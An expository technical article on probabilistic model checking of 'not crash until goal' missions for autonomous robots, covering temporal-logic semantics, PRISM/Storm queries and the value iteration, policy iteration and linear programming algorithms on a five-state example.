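# Probabilistic model checking of "not crash until goal" missions for autonomous agents

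## The mission, the model and the model checker

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for computing how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a requirement. Engineers supply a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and state the requirement as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events in time. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the formula is true. Where the model leaves decisions open, such as the route a robot takes, the program can also find the decisions that maximise this probability. Engineers first applied the method mostly to network protocols and other computer systems, and later to robots and automated vehicles.

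A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building. Its mission is to reach the goal without crashing on the way, or "not crash until goal" for short. Nobody can promise that every trip will succeed. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) trace the uncertainty to the presence of people, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) note in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that the same motor command may not always have the same effect. Checking only whether all trips succeed would give the answer "no" both for a robot that fails once in ten thousand trips and for one that fails every other time, so we need the probability of success to tell them apart.

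Other areas of safety engineering also use requirements of this form. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of an airbag whose probability of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds must be at most one in a million.

### A model with five states

The usual model for the robot is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent picks an action and chance then determines the next state. An example small enough to follow by hand has five states: start, corridor, goal, crash and parked. Its probabilities are made up for illustration.

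| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | ramp | goal 0.90, crash 0.10 |
| start | detour | corridor 1 |
| start | crawl | goal 0.88, parked 0.12 |
| corridor | go | goal 0.80, start 0.15, crash 0.05 |
| corridor | wait | corridor 1 |

The ramp is the direct route, but the robot may crash on it. Crawling avoids that risk, but the robot may get stuck short of the goal, though undamaged. The detour always leads to the corridor, from which the robot may reach the goal, crash, or return to the start.

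The goal, crash and parked states are final. An MDP must have at least one action in every state, so each final state has a single action that returns to that state with probability 1. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same self-loop for a finished board game.

In symbols, an MDP is a tuple

$$M = (S, s_0, A, \delta, AP, L).$$

$S$ is a finite set of states, $s_0$ the initial state and $A$ a finite set of actions. For a state $s$ and an action $a$ available there, $\delta(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. For example, $\delta(\text{start}, \text{ramp})(\text{crash}) = 0.10$. $AP$ is a set of labels, also called atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state. The function $L$ maps each state to the labels that are true in it. Here the state crash carries the label *crash*, the state goal carries the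 label *goal*, and the other three carry neither. The distinction between a state and its label matters more in a realistic model, where thousands of states may carry the label *crash* and the formula mentions only the label.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is a strong assumption. For example, "go" has the same chance of success on the robot's fifth attempt as on its first. If a draining battery changes the odds, the modeller has to include the battery level in the state, which multiplies the number of states. Volk and colleagues use a children's game, in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives, to show how quickly the number of states grows. The model has 90 states with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, and about 22,500 for the full game.

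### Policies and the probability of success

A path is one possible run of the agent, written as a sequence of states. One path through the example is start, corridor, start, corridor, goal, and then goal forever. Another is start, crash, and then crash forever. "Not crash until goal" is either true or false of a single path. It is true if the path reaches the goal at some point and no earlier state is a crash.

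A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule that picks the agent's action. In the general definition, the rule may depend on the whole history so far and may choose randomly between actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. The example has six memoryless policies without randomness, because there are three actions at the start and two in the corridor. With memory there are infinitely many, for instance "take the detour, but if the corridor sends you back three times, take the ramp".

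Once a policy $\sigma$ fixes every choice, only chance remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP, and the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\delta(s,\sigma(s))(s')$. For a policy with memory, Kwiatkowska and Parker build the chain from histories instead, so two visits to the corridor count as different states when the policy treats them differently.

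The chain gives every finite stretch of behaviour a probability, by multiplication along the way. Suppose the policy takes the detour at the start and "go" in the corridor. The stretch start, corridor, start, corridor, goal then has probability 1 × 0.15 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.12. The satisfaction probability of a formula $\psi$ is the total probability of all paths on which $\psi$ holds:

$$\Pr\nolimits_M^{\sigma}(\psi) = \Pr\nolimits_M^{\sigma}(\{\pi \mid \pi \models \psi\}),$$

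where $\pi \models \psi$ means that the path $\pi$ satisfies $\psi$. For the delivery robot, $\psi$ is $\neg\textit{crash} \;\mathsf{U}\; \textit{goal}$, with $\neg$ for "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until".

This probability belongs to a policy as much as to a model. To remove the dependence, one can look for the highest value that any policy achieves:

$$\Pr\nolimits_M^{\max}(\psi) = \sup_{\sigma} \Pr\nolimits_M^{\sigma}(\psi).$$

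"Sup" stands for the least upper bound. In a finite MDP, some policy attains it for a formula of this kind, so "highest" is accurate. Users request this value with a Pmax query, `Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "goal" ]`. Kwiatkowska and colleagues pose the same query for a robot on a grid of six squares, with the label *hazard* in place of *crash*.

### All policies, one policy or the best policy

The same model and formula serve three different tasks, and a reported probability is easy to misread without knowing which task produced it.

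Verifying all policies means proving that the satisfaction probability meets a bound, say at least 0.8, whatever choices are made. Model checkers were developed around this task. It is useful when the designer does not control the choices, such as the order in which parallel processes run or the moves of an attacker. For a delivery robot it is a strict test, because the bound must hold even for the policy that enters the corridor and waits there forever.

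Checking one given policy is a narrower task. The policy may come from a programmer, from machine learning or from an existing product. Combining it with the MDP yields the induced Markov chain, and the model checker computes the probability that this chain satisfies the mission. Simulating the chain many times and counting the successes also estimates this probability, but only from a sample of runs, whereas model checking takes every path of the model into account. Kwiatkowska and Parker consider this exhaustiveness a key strength, especially when a model still has open choices, because a simulator has to resolve them before it can run.

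Synthesis is the search for a policy that meets a bound, or for the best policy, as in a Pmax query. Verification uses nearly the same computation to prove that a bound holds for all policies. For a lower bound $p$, this is true exactly when the minimum probability over policies is at least $p$, whereas a policy that meets the bound exists exactly when the maximum is at least $p$. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, research on probabilistic model checking had given synthesis much less attention than verification, although planning, control theory and reinforcement learning all use MDPs for synthesis.

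A high Pmax value therefore describes what is achievable in the model. It applies to a robot only if the robot follows the policy that the model checker returned, or one equally good.

### What goes in, what comes out, and what the answer covers

Volk and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The user first describes the model, usually in a compact language rather than state by state. In the language of the model checker PRISM, the ramp takes one line, `[ramp] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=3);`, where 0, 2 and 3 stand for start, goal and crash. The program builds the full table of states and transitions from such lines. It then simplifies the model and solves a system of equations to a stated precision. In the last step, it can extract further information, most importantly the optimal policy.

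Hensel and colleagues explain that checking a yes-or-no requirement has three possible outcomes: the requirement holds, it fails, or the model checker runs out of time or memory. The first two results are reliable if the model checker has no bugs.

A model checker's results are reliable for the model it is given. Kwiatkowska and Parker therefore call synthesised controllers correct "with respect to the specified model and property". People supply both the model and the property. If the model assumes that the robot crashes on one ramp trip in ten, but the real robot crashes on one in five, the model checker will correctly calculate a probability that is wrong for that robot.

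The formula may also fail to express what people wanted. Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which concerns independent checks on software, summarises verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" For a mission, verification establishes whether the system meets the formula, and validation establishes whether the formula is what people wanted. A hospital, for example, may mind a crash in a crowded ward far more than a robot parked in a side passage. Whether "not crash until goal" adequately reflects that preference is a matter for validation, and a model checker cannot settle it by computing the satisfaction probability more precisely.

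### From tense logic to Storm

The operator "until" comes from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Arthur Prior developed a formal logic of tenses in the 1950s, and Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 dissertation. Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, to define correctness for programs that should never halt, such as operating systems. He introduced two basic operators, F for "it will be" and G for "henceforth always". His examples were programs, but he noted that the framework fits anything that evolves in discrete steps, and he mentioned robot-driving programs as one possibility. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, calls this paper the "big bang" for the use of temporal logic in program correctness. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of it, describes single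 paths and includes "until", but has no probabilities. In 1994, Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can require that a path property hold with at least, or at most, a given probability.

Tools followed within a few years. Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release came in 2001, according to *PRISM*, a history by its creators, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024). They count more than 850 related papers and describe a shift from verifying protocols towards control problems, including mobile robots that work for long periods. PRISM reached version 4.9 in August 2025. Storm, which also accepts models in PRISM's language, became open source in 2017 after five years of development. Its main aims were speed and exchangeable components. In 2020 Hensel and colleagues wrote that Storm could not yet handle LTL. The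 Storm website now lists support for LTL, PCTL and "reach-avoid" probabilities, which include "not crash until goal". The Storm project (2026) released version 1.14.0 on 20 August.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help someone making a decision about a real robot judge how much to rely on a computed probability. Mathematical proofs show that an algorithm gives the right value for every model of a certain class, but not that the model fits the building. Benchmarks, in which developers run several tools on the same models, show how large a model the tools can handle and how accurate their results are. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers alter the transition probabilities and see how much the computed probability changes.

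Case studies with drones, vehicles and service robots provide evidence from the physical world, but each covers only one machine at one site. When a neural network has learned a policy or a language model has written one, researchers can compute the policy's satisfaction probability and compare it with the best achievable value. Experiments with people measure whether someone who reads or writes a temporal formula understands what it requires, which the other methods do not. Some questions need conceptual argument, because an experiment alone can hardly settle whether a formula over labels can express a requirement such as courtesy.

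## What "not crash until goal" says and what it leaves open

To interpret a satisfaction probability, we need to know which paths count as successes. The paths that satisfy "not crash until goal" include some that the person who gave the order would reject.

### The definition, tested on six paths

The formula mentions only labels, so we first replace each state on a path with the set of labels that are true in it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, call the resulting sequence a word. For a word $w$ and a position $i$ in it, counted from 0, they define until in this way:

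$$w,i \models \varphi_1 \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi_2 \iff \exists j \ge i:\; w,j \models \varphi_2 \;\text{ and }\; w,k \models \varphi_1 \text{ for all } k \text{ with } i \le k < j.$$

A path satisfies the formula if its word satisfies it at position 0. For the delivery robot, this means that some position $j$ has the label *goal* and no position before $j$ has the label *crash*.

| Path | ¬crash U goal | Reason |
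|---|---|---|
| start, corridor, goal, goal, … | true | *goal* at position 2, no *crash* at 0 or 1 |
| start, parked, parked, … | false | *goal* never occurs |
| start, crash, crash, … | false | *goal* never occurs |
| start, crash, goal, goal, … | false | *crash* at position 1, before *goal* |
| start, goal, crash, crash, … | true | *goal* at position 1, no *crash* at 0 |
| start, dock, dock, … (dock has both labels) | true | *goal* at position 1, no *crash* at 0 |

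The first three paths are possible in the five-state model. The others need a larger model in which the robot can continue after a crash or a delivery, or in which one state has both labels.

In the five-state model the crash state is final, so a robot that crashes never reaches the goal. The words "not crash" are therefore redundant there, and a query for "eventually goal" would return the same probability. The words matter only if the robot can continue after a collision. The grid robot of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, whose mission is the similar formula ¬hazard U goal, seems able to continue after entering the hazard square, because they also ask whether the expected number of visits to that square in the first 20 steps is at most 1.5. That bound would be pointless if the robot could enter the square only once.

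Whether the formula is true also depends on how engineers record the word. Tumova and colleagues describe three options: adding an entry whenever the labels change, adding one whenever the robot enters another cell of a finer map, or reading the labels at fixed intervals. With fixed intervals, a brief bump between two readings does not appear in the word, so the formula can be true even though the robot hit a wall.

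### Eventually, always and weak until

Two other common operators are abbreviations for formulas with until:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\varphi \equiv \textit{true} \;\mathsf{U}\; \varphi, \qquad \mathsf{G}\,\varphi \equiv \neg\,\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi.$$

F means "eventually", and F goal is short for *true* U goal. Since *true* holds at every position, F goal requires only that the goal occurs at some point. G means "always". G ¬crash is equivalent to ¬F crash, which means that no position on the path has the label *crash*.

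Weak until, written W, drops the requirement that the awaited event must come. PRISM's *Property Specification*, part of the tool's manual, defines it by

$$a \,\mathsf{W}\, b \equiv (a \,\mathsf{U}\, b) \vee \mathsf{G}\,a.$$

The robot that gets stuck and parks fails ¬crash U goal but satisfies ¬crash W goal, because it never crashes. A robot that never leaves its charger also satisfies the weak formula. The two operators are easy to mix up, and even the manual's example of weak until uses the symbol U, although the explanation beside it describes the weak meaning.

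The choice between ordinary and weak until depends on whether the awaited event is part of the task. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks safety rules on runs of simulated robot arms, shows that ordinary until can raise false alarms. One of its rules requires a stable grip on an object until the robot releases it. If a run ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, ordinary until reports a violation, so the benchmark uses weak until for this rule. Another rule says that a robot that has touched raw food must not touch clean items until it has been through cleaning, but the kitchen simulator offers no cleaning action. Ordinary until would therefore report a violation in every run in which the robot touches raw food, whereas weak until would only forbid the robot from touching clean items afterwards.

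The purpose of a delivery is to arrive, so ordinary until is the better choice for it. Published catalogues of missions do not settle which until to use for other tasks. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) compiles 22 reusable formulas, starting from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. Its "past avoidance" pattern uses ordinary until, but is illustrated with a conditional instruction: if the robot enters one location, it should not have visited a certain other location before. A robot that enters neither location obeys this instruction but violates the formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) points out that an older catalogue for software, by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, uses weak until in the corresponding place.

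### After the goal

Once the robot has reached the goal without a crash, no later event can make ¬crash U goal false. Formulas with this property are called co-safe. PRISM's manual describes them as true within a finite time and true forever from then on. In an example from Menghi and colleagues, the robot enters the forbidden location immediately after the awaited one, and the mission still counts as accomplished. Likewise, a delivery robot that crashes after handing over its parcel has fulfilled its mission.

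If the ban on crashing is meant to last after the agent reaches the goal, the formula should be G ¬crash ∧ F goal, "always not crash and eventually goal". Every path that satisfies this formula also satisfies ¬crash U goal, because a path that never crashes doesn't crash before the goal. The converse is false, since the path start, goal, crash satisfies only ¬crash U goal.

The wording of an instruction sometimes shows which formula people want. Schön and colleagues translate "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" with "always" and "eventually", but "stay out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4" with "until". Real requirements are often less clear. Menghi and colleagues had two analysts match 436 requirements from robot development tools to patterns. At least one analyst found an ambiguity in 102 of them. In another 156, neither analyst found an ambiguity, but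 they chose different patterns.

The stronger formula, G ¬crash ∧ F goal, has a drawback for a robot that works indefinitely. If each delivery carries an independent crash risk of 1%, the robot completes 100 deliveries without crashing with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and over an endless series the probability of never crashing is zero. If the robot is free to stop, a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will make one delivery and then stand still forever. A formula about each single trip may be closer to what the robot's owners want.

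Control engineers also use "reach-avoid-stay" missions, but the name has no fixed meaning, so readers need the formula to tell which mission is meant. In *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the system must reach the target, stay there and avoid obstacles at all times. In *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025), the name means "eventually goal and always safe", which allows the robot to leave the goal again.

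### A bound on crashes alone

A safety engineer might prefer to limit crashes directly. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, sets two requirements for a robot side by side:

$$P_{\le 0.01}(\mathsf{F}\,\textit{collision}) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg\textit{collision} \;\mathsf{U}\; \textit{goal}).$$

In general, neither requirement implies the other, even though the two numbers add up to 1. A robot that never moves has a collision probability of zero, so it meets the first requirement, but it never reaches the goal. A robot that delivers reliably but often crashes on the way home can meet the second and fail the first. If the run ends at the goal, the second requirement does imply the first, because at most 1% of runs can then fail in any way.

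Four policies for the five-state model show how much depends on the choice of formula:

| Policy | ¬crash U goal | ¬crash W goal | G ¬crash ∧ F goal | F crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ramp | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| always detour, then go | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| crawl | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| detour, then wait forever | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third columns agree because the goal state is final, so nothing can go wrong after it. Under weak until, crawling and waiting forever tie for first. They also have the same crash probability, although crawling delivers 88% of the parcels and waiting forever delivers none.

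### Ties, delays and two kinds of failure

The until formula requires the robot not to crash at any position before the goal, but it doesn't restrict the goal position itself. A robot that arrives by hitting the delivery counter may therefore end in a state that is both *goal* and *crash*, and the formula is still true. The same problem can arise with the query `P=? [ !proc2_terminate U proc1_terminate ]`, which PRISM's manual gives for the probability that process 1 terminates before process 2. If the model allows both to terminate in the same step, the query counts that outcome as process 1 terminating first.

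A small change repairs the formula:

$$\neg\textit{crash} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\textit{goal} \wedge \neg\textit{crash}).$$

Now the state in which the agent reaches the goal must also be free of a crash, so the path that ends in the dock state fails. To check whether the repair is necessary, the modeller can use `filter(count, "goal" & "crash")` in PRISM to count the states that carry both labels. If there are none, the two formulas are equivalent on this model.

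Control theorists often assume that no state is both "crash" and "goal". *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) places the target region inside the safe region, and *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) makes the target and the region to avoid disjoint. Both call the mission "reach-avoid". When someone applies a result from this literature to a model in which the labels overlap, the assumption no longer holds, and nothing in the formula shows this.

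The treatment of the last instant can vary even within one text. Tumova and colleagues also cover signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals such as the distance to an obstacle. Their definition of when an until formula is true in STL leaves out the instant of arrival, but their definition of robustness, a number that measures how clearly a signal satisfies or violates a formula, includes it. Suppose a robot reads its sensors at intervals, takes only one reading inside the goal, and that reading is the first to show a collision. The formula is then true, but its robustness is negative.

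Until also requires the agent to reach the goal in a finite number of steps, but sets no limit on that number. In the five-state model, a policy that waits in the corridor for ten thousand steps before "go" has the same 0.941 success probability as one that goes at once. Any finite wait leaves the probability unchanged, but waiting forever reduces it to zero. Users who care about time have to include it in the formula, for example with a step limit on until.

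Finally, the formula does not distinguish between a robot that crashes before reaching the goal and one that simply never reaches it. The negation of ¬crash U goal, written with PRISM's "release" operator, R, is the single formula crash R ¬goal, which is true in both cases. The satisfaction probability is 1 minus the probability of this negation, so a given probability of either failure lowers it by the same amount.

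This affects the choice of policy. Always taking the detour succeeds with probability 0.941 and crashes with probability 0.059. Crawling succeeds with probability 0.88 and never crashes. A Pmax query therefore selects the detour. Over 1,000 trips, the detour would on average produce 61 more deliveries than crawling but also 59 crashes, while crawling would leave the robot stuck 120 times. If a crash is as bad as getting stuck, the detour is the better policy. If we measure harm relative to a successful delivery, crawling is better once a crash is more than about 2.04 times as bad as getting stuck (0.12 divided by 0.0588). Many owners would put the ratio far higher, at least where the robot might run into a person.

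Treating a crash before the goal and a failure to arrive as equally bad matters less when the required probability is very high. If a policy satisfies ¬crash U goal with probability at least 0.99, the two kinds of failure together make up at most 1% of runs. At 0.941 the limit is 5.9%, so one kind of failure can replace the other in many more runs.

### Thresholds and Pmax queries

In the five-state model, the number 2 stands for the goal state and 3 for the crash state. A PRISM user can define the labels and ask about the mission as follows:

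```
label "goal"  = s=2;
label "crash" = s=3;

Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "goal" ];
P>=0.99 [ !"crash" U "goal" ];
```

`!` means "not", `&` means "and", and `|` means "or". These logical operators bind more tightly than the temporal ones, so `!"crash" U "goal"` means "(not crash) until goal" and needs no brackets. The stronger mission, `(G !"crash") & (F "goal")`, does need them.

Storm accepts the same two queries. Its query language guide, *Properties*, lists U, F, G and time-limited versions of U and F among the path formulas, but not W. A user can still find the highest probability of ¬crash W goal using only U. The weak formula fails exactly when a crash comes before any arrival at the goal, so its highest probability is 1 minus the result of `Pmin=? [ !"goal" U ("crash" & !"goal") ]`.

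The last two lines of the PRISM example cover different sets of policies. On an MDP, the threshold `P>=0.99` is a verification task that returns true only if every policy reaches 0.99, so the minimum probability over policies is compared with the bound. For an upper bound such as `P<=0.01 [ F "crash" ]`, the maximum is used. Storm follows the same rule unless the user writes `min` or `max`. The Pmax query instead returns the probability achieved by the best policy.

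This can surprise a designer who enters a threshold to find out whether a good policy exists. In the five-state model, even `P>=0.01 [ !"crash" U "goal" ]` returns false, because the policy that waits in the corridor forever never reaches the goal. The designer can find out from the Pmax query, which returns 0.941, so some policy meets a threshold of 0.9 but none meets 0.99.

When the policy is already fixed, the same threshold applies only to that policy. Gross has language models write policies and checks thresholds on the Markov chain that each policy induces. He then uses the Pmax value of the whole MDP as a reference for how good a policy could have been. PRISM also treats thresholds differently in queries that combine several requirements. Inside `multi(...)`, at least one policy must meet the threshold together with the other requirements, whereas the same threshold outside the brackets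 must hold for all policies.

A threshold also leaves the designer more freedom than a maximum. If a success probability of 0.85 is enough, the ramp, the detour and crawling all qualify, and the designer can choose crawling because it never crashes. The Pmax query selects the detour because its success probability is 0.061 higher, but the two probabilities it compares don't distinguish crashes from other failures.

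## How the best policy and its probability are computed

In the five-state model, the Pmax query returns 0.941, and the policy that attains it takes the detour and then "go". We could find this by trying all six memoryless policies. A model with 50 states and three actions per state has $3^{50}$ memoryless policies, about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to try, so model checkers solve equations instead. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard algorithms for setting up and solving these equations.

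### From "until" to reaching the goal

The model checker first makes the goal and crash states final. The first such state on a path decides whether the formula is true, so the model checker can replace all actions in these states with a single self-loop without changing the satisfaction probability. In the new model $M'$, a path satisfies the mission exactly if it reaches a goal state at some point:

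$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}^{\max}(\neg\textit{crash}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{goal}) = \Pr\nolimits_{M'}^{\max}(\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}).$$

The five-state model already has this form. The step matters when the robot can keep driving after a collision, because a search for paths to the goal would otherwise count paths that include a crash.

The remaining task is a reachability problem. Let $T$ be the set of goal states and $x_s$ the highest probability of reaching $T$ from state $s$. The algorithms compute $x_s$ for every state, even if the user only needs the probability for the start state, because $x_s$ depends on the values of the states that can follow $s$.

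### States with probability 0 or 1

For some states, the model checker can determine the answer from the model's graph alone, using which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

To find the states with $x_s = 0$, it begins with the set $R = T$ and keeps adding states from which some action may lead into $R$:

$$R \leftarrow R \cup \{\, s \mid \exists a\; \exists s' \in R:\; \delta(s,a)(s') > 0 \,\}.$$

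In the example, $R$ starts as {goal}. The first round adds the start and the corridor, and the second adds nothing. The remaining states, crash and parked, cannot reach the goal under any policy, so their value is 0.

The search for states with $x_s = 1$ uses two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set of candidates, which at first contains every state. The inner loop works outwards from the goal and collects each state that has an action whose possible successors are all candidates and include at least one state already collected. The collected states become the candidates for the next pass of the outer loop.

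On the first pass, the inner loop collects the goal, the start and the corridor, so crash and parked are no longer candidates. On the second pass, "ramp", "crawl" and "go" no longer qualify, because each may lead to a crash or to the parked state. "Detour" and "wait" lead only to the corridor, which is still a candidate but which the loop has not collected on this pass, so they don't qualify either and only the goal remains. If the algorithm did not require progress towards the goal, "wait" would qualify, and a robot standing still in the corridor would appear certain to deliver its parcel.

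Forejt and colleagues explain that the numerical methods often need the states with value 0 as input, and that knowing both sets can reduce rounding errors and save time.

### The Bellman equations

For the remaining states, the best probability is the one that the best available action offers. If $S_0$ is the set of states with value 0, then

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \in S_0,\\ \displaystyle\max_{a}\sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

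These are Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. According to Baier, Hermanns and Katoen's *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, he introduced MDPs in 1957 with the problem of when to inspect or repair a machine that may break down or produce defective items.

For the delivery robot, two unknowns are left:

$$x_{\text{start}} = \max(0.90,\; x_{\text{corridor}},\; 0.88),$$
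$$x_{\text{corridor}} = \max(0.80 + 0.15\,x_{\text{start}},\; x_{\text{corridor}}).$$

The three terms for the start correspond to "ramp", "detour" and "crawl". In the corridor, "go" succeeds at once with probability 0.80 and returns the robot to the start with probability 0.15. The term for "wait" is the value of the corridor itself.

The equations contain only one value per state, although a policy may in general use its whole history and choose at random. For this kind of mission, neither memory nor randomness raises the highest probability. Suppose the robot is in the corridor for the fifth time. It has neither crashed nor delivered, or the mission would be over. Because the model is Markov and the formula sets no time limit, the robot's prospects are the same as on its first visit, and so is its best action. A random choice between two actions succeeds with a weighted average of their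 probabilities, which cannot exceed the higher one. Baier and colleagues state the general result that in every finite MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains the maximum. The argument would fail with a step limit, because the best action could then depend on how many steps are left.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from 0 for every state outside $T$ and applies the right-hand side of the equations again and again:

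$$x^{0}_s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x^{n}_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x^{n-1}_{s'} \quad\text{for } s\notin T\cup S_0.$$

| Round | start | corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.94025 |
| 5 | 0.94025 | 0.94025 |

The entry $x^n_s$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal from $s$ within $n$ steps. For example, within three steps of the start, the robot can take the detour, try "go", and use the ramp if it lands back at the start. This plan succeeds with probability 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.935.

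As $n$ grows, both values approach the solution of $x = 0.80 + 0.15x$, which is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.9412. The remaining error shrinks to 15% of its size every two rounds but never reaches zero, so the program usually stops once no value changes by more than a small threshold. This does not guarantee that the values are within that threshold of the limit.

A variant called Gauss–Seidel value iteration uses each new value as soon as it is available. If the program updates the start first, the corridor's update can use the 0.9 from the same round, so its value reaches 0.935 in round 1 and 0.94025 in round 2. This halves the number of rounds in this example.

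### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration moves from one complete policy to a better one. It begins with any deterministic memoryless policy $\sigma$ and computes the success probability $p_s$ of each state under it. With the policy fixed, the equations contain no maximum, so this is an ordinary linear system once the graph search has set the states that cannot reach the goal to 0. The algorithm then looks for better actions:

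$$\sigma'(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot p_{s'},$$

but keeps the old action unless another one is strictly better. From a poor first guess, the example takes three policies:

| Policy | start | corridor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ramp, wait | 0.90 | 0 | "go" gives 0.935 in the corridor |
| ramp, go | 0.90 | 0.935 | "detour" gives 0.935 at the start |
| detour, go | 0.941 | 0.941 | none |

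The algorithm must come to an end, because there are finitely many such policies and each change improves on the last.

Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints, replaces every maximum with inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} x_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x_{s'} \;\text{ for all } s \notin T\cup S_0 \text{ and all } a,$$

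with $x_s = 1$ on $T$ and $x_s = 0$ on $S_0$. It may seem odd to minimise when looking for a maximum. The constraints require each value to be at least as high as every action offers, so they admit only the true values and values that are too high. Minimising then picks out the true ones. For the robot, the constraint for "detour" is $x_{\text{start}} \ge x_{\text{corridor}}$ and the one for "go" is $x_{\text{corridor}} \ge 0.80 + 0.15\,x_{\text{start}}$. Together they give $x_{\text{start}} \ge 0.80 + 0.15\,x_{\text{start}}$, so the smallest possible value is again 0.80/0.85.

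Linear programming needs only polynomial time, whereas policy iteration and the variants of value iteration generally need exponential time in the worst case (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, 2026). The same paper reports that most entrants in tool competitions nevertheless rely on variants of value iteration. Value iteration was also the default in both PRISM and Storm when *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) appeared.

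Forejt and colleagues compared the methods on eight problems with between 166,000 and 1.9 million states, leaving out linear programming because it did not scale to models of that size. On one model of a consensus protocol, ordinary value iteration took 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds. The Gauss–Seidel variant took 35,403 rounds and 190 seconds, and policy iteration took 196 seconds, although it examined only six policies. Gauss–Seidel was the fastest on all eight problems. These results show that the worst case need not occur in practice, but the timings are from 2011 and cover only eight problems, so they don't establish which method will be fastest on another model.

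### Waiting and the least solution

The action "wait" gives the Bellman equations more than one solution. If we set both unknowns to 1, the equation for the start becomes max(0.90, 1, 0.88) = 1 and the equation for the corridor becomes max(0.95, 1) = 1. Both hold, although no policy delivers with certainty. Any common value between 0.9412 and 1 also solves the equations. This happens because the term for "wait" is the corridor's own value, so the corridor's equation can hold even for a value that no policy achieves.

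The true probabilities are the least solution of the equations, and value iteration from 0 finds it. Let $y$ be any solution with values between 0 and 1. Then $x^0 \le y$ in every state. The right-hand side of the equations never falls when the values in it rise, so if $x^{n-1} \le y$, then $x^{n} \le y$. The limit of value iteration, which is the true probability, is therefore at most $y$. If the program started from 1 instead of 0 in the two undecided states, their values would stay at 1.

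"Wait" is a simple case of an end component. This is a set of states, with one or more chosen actions in each, that meets two conditions:

- none of the chosen actions can lead out of the set;
- by using them, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

The corridor with the action "wait" is an end component. The start and the corridor, with the actions "detour" and "go", do not form one, because "go" may lead to the goal or to a crash. If the corridor also had an action "back" that always returned the robot to the start, the two states with "detour" and "back" would form an end component, and the robot could move between them forever without taking a self-loop.

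Inside an end component, the agent can move to whichever state has the best way out, so all the component's states have the same maximum probability. A model checker can therefore remove the false solutions by merging each end component among the undecided states into one state and keeping only the actions that may leave it. In the five-state model, this deletes "wait", and the equations then have exactly one solution.

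Minimal probabilities don't have this problem, because the graph search already assigns 0 to every state from which some policy can avoid the goal forever. Here these states include the start and the corridor.

### Reading off the policy

Once the values are known, choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state does not always give an optimal policy. It works at the start, where only "detour" reaches 0.9412. In the corridor, however, "go" gives 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.9412 = 0.9412, and "wait" also gives 0.9412. If the program breaks the tie in favour of "wait", it reports a success probability of 0.9412 with a policy that never delivers anything. Kwiatkowska and Parker warn that maximum probabilities need more care here than minimum ones, for which any locally best action works.

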